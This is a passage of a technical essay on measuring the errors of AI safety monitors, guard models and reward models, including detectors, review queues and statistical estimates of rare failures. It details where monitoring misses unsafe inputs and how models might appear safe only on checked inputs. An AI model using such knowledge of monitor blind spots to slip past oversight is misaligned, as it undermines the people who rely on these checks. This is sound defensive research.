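Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data cut the 98.4% to 7.6% with no loss of recall.

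So the false positive rate of 1% applied only to familiar conversations. If 1% of a service's harmless traffic were as unfamiliar as the Swahili conversations, the monitor with Mahalanobis distance would flag about 2% of harmless traffic overall. A guard model without a detector, set to flag 2% of familiar safe conversations, had an average recall of 44.1%, compared with 44.8% with the detector. A small share of unfamiliar traffic could therefore cancel the detector's advantage.

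A milder option was to prompt a language model for its confidence that a conversation was safe. Combined with the guard model, this raised average recall to only 41.2% but flagged just 1.1% of the Swahili conversations.

Unsafe inputs can also look entirely familiar, and no measure of unfamiliarity will flag those that do. Some leaks of another customer's address are like this. In MOOD, the activations for sycophantic and controlling responses were close to those for familiar conversations, and Mahalanobis distance improved recall on them relatively little.

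### What happens after an evaluator abstains

When a monitor abstains, the system still has to decide what to do with the response. If it releases an unsafe response, the result is the same as a missed detection. If it blocks everything the monitor abstains on, harmless unfamiliar inputs become false alarms, and in the Swahili test that would have shut out nearly all the users. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven abstention can itself be harmful, and that collecting more representative training data is sometimes better. A developer can also pass the input to a person or to a stronger model, as in the cascade from probe to language model. With a reward model, the developer can leave the response out of training or pay for a human label.

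Human review limits how often an evaluator can usefully abstain. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 50 reviewers can each check 200. They can review 10,000 conversations, or 0.1% of the total. Suppose also that 100 conversations a day are unsafe, and that the monitor performs like the guard model with both detectors. Feng and colleagues give its recall at three thresholds, with a figure at 1% that differs slightly from their main result. If reviewers pick flagged conversations at random, the outcome is roughly this:

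| Safe conversations flagged | Flags per day | Recall | Share of flags reviewed | Unsafe conversations reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 35.5% | 20% | 7 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 44.8% | 10% | 4 or 5 |
| 2% | 200,000 | 50.2% | 5% | 2 or 3 |

Recall rises from row to row, but reviewers find fewer unsafe conversations because the queue grows faster than recall. If reviewers start with the highest scores, the extra flags have no effect because nobody reaches them.

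A change in traffic can overwhelm the reviewers even if the threshold stays the same. With Mahalanobis distance, 100,000 new conversations a day in Swahili would add 98,400 flags, almost ten times what the reviewers can handle. Adding 20 examples to the reference data would reduce that to 7,600, which is still three quarters of their capacity. Someone also has to confirm that the added examples are harmless, because an unsafe conversation among them would make the detector less likely to flag similar ones.

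## Estimating how often an evaluator fails

Reviewing flagged inputs shows how many of the flags are correct, but not how many unsafe inputs the monitor missed. To estimate the number missed, a developer needs correct verdicts on a sample that includes inputs the monitor let through. A random sample works well when failures are common, but when they are rare, the developer has to label very many inputs to find them. Researchers have developed methods that need fewer tests, but have mostly tried them on language model outputs rather than on the verdicts of reward models or monitors.

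### Random tests and the rule of three

Suppose an evaluator fails on a share $p$ of deployment inputs. If a developer draws $n$ of these inputs independently, the chance of finding no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \le \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an evaluator has no failures in n tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 10,000 tests give an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion inputs. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

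Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. Kaur also asks how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another twice as high. With 520 tests, the size of a common set of harmful prompts, a clean result is 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely distinguishes the two lower rates. Kaur studies harmful answers from language models, but the calculation depends only on the number of tests, so it applies equally to an evaluator's verdicts.

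The tests must be independent. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 variants of each of 100 requests, and the evaluator treats all variants of a request alike, they amount to 100 tests and the upper limit is 3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero failure counts that AI companies had published for their models. One came from repeated attempts at a single task, and another counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each. Neither the number of attempts in the first nor the number of tasks in the second can simply be used as $n$ in the formula. A reported rate of 0% without the number of tests is even less informative, since it may be rounded.

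The upper limit also holds only for the distribution the developer sampled. If some inputs later become up to 40 times as common, as in the earlier example of long conversations, a limit of 3 in 10,000 rises to 120 in 10,000.

### Auditing the inputs a monitor did not flag

The monitor described earlier flags 90 unsafe inputs and misses ten others among the 9,989,910 it leaves unflagged. If a developer labels a random 10,000 of the unflagged inputs, there is a 99% chance that the sample contains none of the ten. If it contains none, then by the rule of three the monitor could have missed up to about 3,000 unsafe inputs, so its recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. To show that recall is at least 50%, the developer would have to label about 333,000 unflagged inputs and find none unsafe.

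Developers can concentrate the audit on inputs that scored just below the threshold. Suppose they label 5,000 of the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged inputs and 5,000 of the remaining unflagged inputs. Each missed input they find represents an estimated 20 in the first group or 1,978 in the second. If they find none in either sample, the upper limit is 60 missed inputs in the first group and about 5,900 in the second. The audit is therefore informative about inputs just below the threshold, but not about unsafe inputs that the monitor confidently scored as safe.

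Every audit needs a judge to decide which verdicts were wrong, and the judge's own errors can swamp the count. If the judge wrongly calls one acceptable input in 1,000 unsafe, an audit of 10,000 unflagged inputs produces about ten apparent misses. Scaled up to all the unflagged traffic, that suggests 10,000 missed inputs when there are really ten. A developer who knows the judge's recall $R_J$ and false positive rate $F_J$ can correct for this. If the judge calls a share $q$ of the sample unsafe, the true share is

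$$\pi = \frac{q - F_J}{R_J - F_J}$$

But here $\pi$ is about one in a million, so the correction helps only if the developer knows $F_J$ with an error smaller than one in a million.

The judge can also make the same mistakes as the monitor. A judge that overlooks every unsafe input the monitor overlooked will find no failures, however large the audit. The judge therefore has to be better than the evaluator on the inputs the evaluator gets wrong, which high average accuracy does not guarantee. Giving the judge more information can help as much as making it more skilled, as it did in Xu's leak experiments when the models also had the user's true value.

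The judge's standard also determines what counts as a failure. Kaur points out that a stricter judge, who counts borderline responses as failures, will measure a higher rate for the same model.

For a reward model, the equivalent audit samples the responses the model ranked highest, because training reinforces those. A better judge then compares them with the responses the reward model ranked lower.

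### Covering conditions and kinds of input

Random samples contain few unusual combinations of conditions, so testers sometimes choose the combinations deliberately. Suppose they describe each input by 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it contains code, is in English or includes a tool result. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, full combinations. Yet eight tests are enough to include all four combinations of values for every pair of attributes:

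1. In the first test, set every attribute to "no".
2. For each attribute, pick a different set of four of the remaining seven tests, and set the attribute to "yes" in those four. There are 35 such sets, which is enough for 20 attributes.

Any two attributes are both "no" in the first test. Any two sets of four tests chosen from seven must overlap, so both attributes are "yes" in at least one test. The two sets differ but are the same size, so each attribute is also "yes" in some test where the other is "no".

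Software testers use such designs because many faults depend on only a few conditions. In 2004, Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo reported that the software failures they studied each involved a combination of at most six conditions. A neural evaluator may not behave like this, since its verdict can depend on many features at once. Testing every pair also leaves most larger combinations untested. Any five attributes have 32 combinations of values, and eight tests can include at most a quarter of them.

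This kind of coverage does not measure how often an evaluator fails, because it does not account for how common each combination is in deployment, attributes that nobody listed, or differences between inputs with the same attributes. For example, an evaluator may correctly judge one English message containing code and misjudge another.

A different measure estimates how much of deployment consists of kinds of input that a random sample missed. Suppose kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of inputs. The chance that kind $i$ is absent from a sample of $n$ is $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected total share of the missing kinds, called the unseen mass, is

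$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

Let $N_1$ be the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the sample. Its expected value is $\sum_i n p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$, and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

which is the expected unseen mass for a sample with one input fewer. So $N_1/n$ is a good estimate of the unseen mass, even though the developer knows none of the $p_i$. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

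For example, a developer could sort 10,000 agent sessions by which tools the agent used. If 400 combinations of tools occur exactly once, about 4% of new sessions will use a combination not in the sample. If the monitor fails on 0.1% of sessions with familiar combinations, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 4.1%.

The Good-Turing estimate does not measure whether the evaluator's verdicts are correct, on familiar or unfamiliar kinds of input, and it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. It also depends heavily on how a kind is defined. Nearly all deployment inputs belong to unseen kinds if every distinct text counts as its own kind, but almost none do if inputs are grouped by language.

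### Forecasting from the highest-risk queries

A test that ends without a failure can still contain evidence about how close the model came to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast harmful outputs in deployments much larger than the test. They measured each query's elicitation probability $p$, the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a $p$ of 0.1% will usually seem harmless after one response. They then converted $p$ to an elicitation score:

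$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests how to extrapolate. For a broad family of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above $\psi$ is nearly a straight line when $\psi$ is high:

$$\ln \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0$$

Jones and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the probability to $1/n$ gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, which is their forecast of the highest score in a deployment of $n$ queries:

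$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Suppose the fitted line from a test of 1,000 queries puts one query in 100 above an elicitation probability of 0.1% and one in 1,000 above 1%. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\ln p$ by two thirds.

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability on the line |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

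The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some were very far off, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A method that fitted a curve to all the scores, instead of the ten highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

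In those tests, the behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. A smaller test sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term. The average forecasting error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

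Many low-risk queries can also add up to a high risk. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk by drawing many elicitation probabilities from the test data and the extrapolated line. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

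The extrapolation fails if the highest scores in the test do not belong to the same tail as the highest scores in deployment. For example, a model might always give harmful answers to queries containing a certain phrase, which appears in one query in a million. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 0.1% chance of including the phrase. If the test missed it, the table's forecast for a million queries would still be 26%, but the true maximum would be 100% if any of those queries contained the phrase. A change in users or topics could cause the same problem. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as their tests.

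The method does not transfer directly to monitors, because many of them always give the same verdict on the same input. The probability of failure on that input is then either 0 or 1, so there is nothing to extrapolate. A developer could instead fit the tail of the monitor's scores, using the highest scores of acceptable inputs to forecast false alarms and the lowest scores of unsafe inputs to forecast misses. Both forecasts would require correctly labelled inputs, and a mislabelled input could easily have one of the ten most extreme scores. Jones and colleagues tested only the outputs of language models, so the accuracy of such forecasts for monitors is unknown.

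### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common during the test and then corrects for having done so. If the test draws inputs from a distribution $T$ instead of the deployment distribution $Q$, the failure rate under $Q$ is

$$\Pr_Q(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\left[\frac{Q(x)}{T(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{failure on } x\}\right]$$

Suppose a monitor fails on 10% of inputs that contain a rare file format, and never on others. If one deployment input in 100,000 contains the format, the overall failure rate is one in a million. A developer who samples deployment inputs at random would need a million tests to expect one failure. But if half of 1,000 test inputs contain the format, the developer can expect 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of $0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002$, and $50 \times 0.00002 / 1{,}000$ gives the correct rate of one in a million.

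The developer has to know roughly where the failures are. The estimate is correct on average as long as $T$ can produce every failing input, but if some failures are extremely rare under $T$, most individual estimates will be too low. Most tests will include none of those failures, and any that do turn up will have a huge weight.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to a language model's responses to a fixed query. The paper first showed that testing one response per request can make a model look much safer than it is. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, a judging model classified 1.6% of the responses as harmful. When Llama generated 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests had at least one response that the judging model classified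 as harmful.

To avoid drawing so many samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding to its activations a vector that makes refusals less likely. They drew responses from this version and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This ratio can grow very large over a long response, but the researchers could limit it by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by using the unsafe version for only the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

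Small changes in wording had a large effect on the results. The researchers had another language model reword each request 25 times, without trying to get around the tested model's safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% for the most harmful rewording. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond when other users word the same request differently.

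These figures measure how often the judging model called a response harmful, which may differ from how often a response was harmful. Repeated sampling can expose the judge's rare errors as well as the tested model's, and the judge's false alarms add up over 10,000 responses. This does not show that the 74.0% is wrong, but Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a possible source of error.

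The same technique could estimate how often a prompted monitor approves a particular unsafe trace, if the monitor's reasoning varies from run to run. The developer would have to know in advance that the trace is unsafe.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be a language model's top choice for the next token. They ran models with one, two or four layers on eight types of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. They chose tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and measured the true values by running each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each estimation method could use only $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs, so ordinary sampling would usually find no input for which the token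 was the top choice.

Two of their methods used importance sampling, which meant searching for inputs likely to produce the token and weighting the results. The other two used what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which needs no input that produces the token. The better of these splits each activation vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, which turns 65,536 real activation vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

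Suppose the token appears only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 1,000 inputs. The sample contains about 66 inputs with an unusual first part and 66 with an unusual second part, but probably none with both. Combining the parts gives about 4,300 artificial vectors with both, which is one in a million of all the combinations. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent. But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and if the two unusual values always occurred together, the true rate would be one in 1,000.

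Importance sampling gave the best results in 2024, but the researchers remained interested in extrapolation because searching for failures is sometimes hopeless. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but estimating that output's probability is easy if you treat the function as random.

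*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) re-evaluated the methods on the same data. Wu and Hilton's 2024 comparison used a measure of error that is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Because those probabilities are unknown in practice, Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates with a measure that stays finite at zero.

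They also tested a new method based on splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If $s$ measures how close the model is to producing the token, and $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ are increasing thresholds, then

$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \Pr(s \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

If nine thresholds each keep a tenth of the remaining cases, the product of those fractions is $10^{-9}$. After each threshold, the method copies the surviving activation vectors and changes the copies at random, keeping a change only if the result stays above the threshold.

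| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returns zero |
| Combining parts of activations | Estimates too high, especially for the rarest tokens |
| Splitting | Less biased, but errors vary more from token to token |

The best method depends on whether underestimates matter more than overestimates. When the two had similar penalties, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as combining activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates had a much larger penalty, combining activations did better because its estimates were usually too high. The measurements used as true values were also uncertain. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in $2^{32}$ inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%.

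Splitting in activation space can produce vectors that no real text would cause. It also assumes that activations follow a particular statistical distribution, and its estimates are wrong if they do not. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to prompts instead, so it does not need activations. The researchers generate prompts from random vectors and estimate how often a model writes an extremely long or repetitive response, with as few as 200 tests. But these are not ordinary users' prompts, and the estimates vary greatly with how the researchers generate the prompts. They therefore warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment.

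None of these experiments measured an evaluator's errors. A guard model's verdict can also be a single token, so a developer could in principle use the same methods to estimate how often it outputs "safe" on unsafe inputs. But the inputs have to stay unsafe, and a search that changes a dangerous request until the guard model accepts it may end with a harmless request, which would not count as an error.

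### Estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC hopes to estimate rare behaviour by analysing how a network computes its output. For example, suppose a network signals a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of the signal is $10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$. Observing the signal once by random sampling would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million samples each, or three million in total.

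This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, their joint probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent. So the analysis has to establish how the conditions are related.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for every type of network and every level of precision, there is a mechanistic method at least as accurate as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is never to assume that a network behaves on unchecked inputs as it did on checked ones.

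For example, a function might return $+1$ or $-1$ on each of a billion inputs, with no known reason to favour either. Someone checks 100 inputs and finds $+1$ on 60 of them and $-1$ on 40. Sampling gives an estimated average of 0.2. A mechanistic estimate adds up the 100 known values and counts the rest as zero, which gives $20/10^9$. If the true average is far from zero, ARC expects some structure in the function to explain why, and the mechanistic method would need a description of that structure.

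ARC's main technique so far is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The method starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input.

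Take a neuron that computes $z = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and outputs $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, then $z$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. The neuron's average output is therefore exactly

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)] = \frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.99$$

The outputs are no longer normal, so the method's approximations for later layers must include higher-order cumulants. A few orders are enough in a wide network with random weights, because each neuron adds up many weakly related numbers and the sums are nearly normal.

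Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that other methods can estimate a network's expected output faster than sampling. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. To reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in a network with layers of width $n$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Their best method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, if the number of layers is fixed and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions and random weights.

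The researchers also tested networks that use the activation function in the example. With four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions of the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much computation as sampling for the same accuracy. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most orders did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised the program.

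The advantage was larger for rare events. In one test, the researchers estimated how often a value inside the network would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. The typical error was less than 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, which are 100 times too small to measure with that many samples. The method remained better than the alternatives until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times too small to measure this way.

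These results do not yet extend to trained networks. Training gives the weights structure, which can make particular higher-order cumulants matter much more, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains. Tracking every higher-order cumulant is impractical, so ARC hopes to record structure as it forms during training and use the record to decide which ones to track. ARC acknowledges that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this.

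Another problem is that the experiments used normally distributed numbers, but nobody has a formula for the messages people send to a chatbot. ARC proposes learning the distribution of inputs from real examples and analysing only the network mechanistically. The reasoning is that training might have shaped the network to look safe on the inputs people check, whereas nothing has shaped the inputs in that way. But an estimate of rare failures would still be wrong if the learned distribution left out the rare inputs that cause them.

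Even a perfect method of this kind would measure only what someone can define formally. ARC gives the example of estimating how often a model writes code with bugs, where "has a bug" means that GPT-4 answers yes when asked. The result would be the rate at which GPT-4 reports bugs, which includes false alarms and leaves out the bugs it misses. Estimating how often GPT-4 is wrong would require a formal definition of a bug that doesn't depend on GPT-4's answer. A precise specification might provide one for code. Judgements such as whether advice is harmful would need a mathematical standard of good behaviour, which ARC lists among the missing parts of its plan and has spent very little time on.
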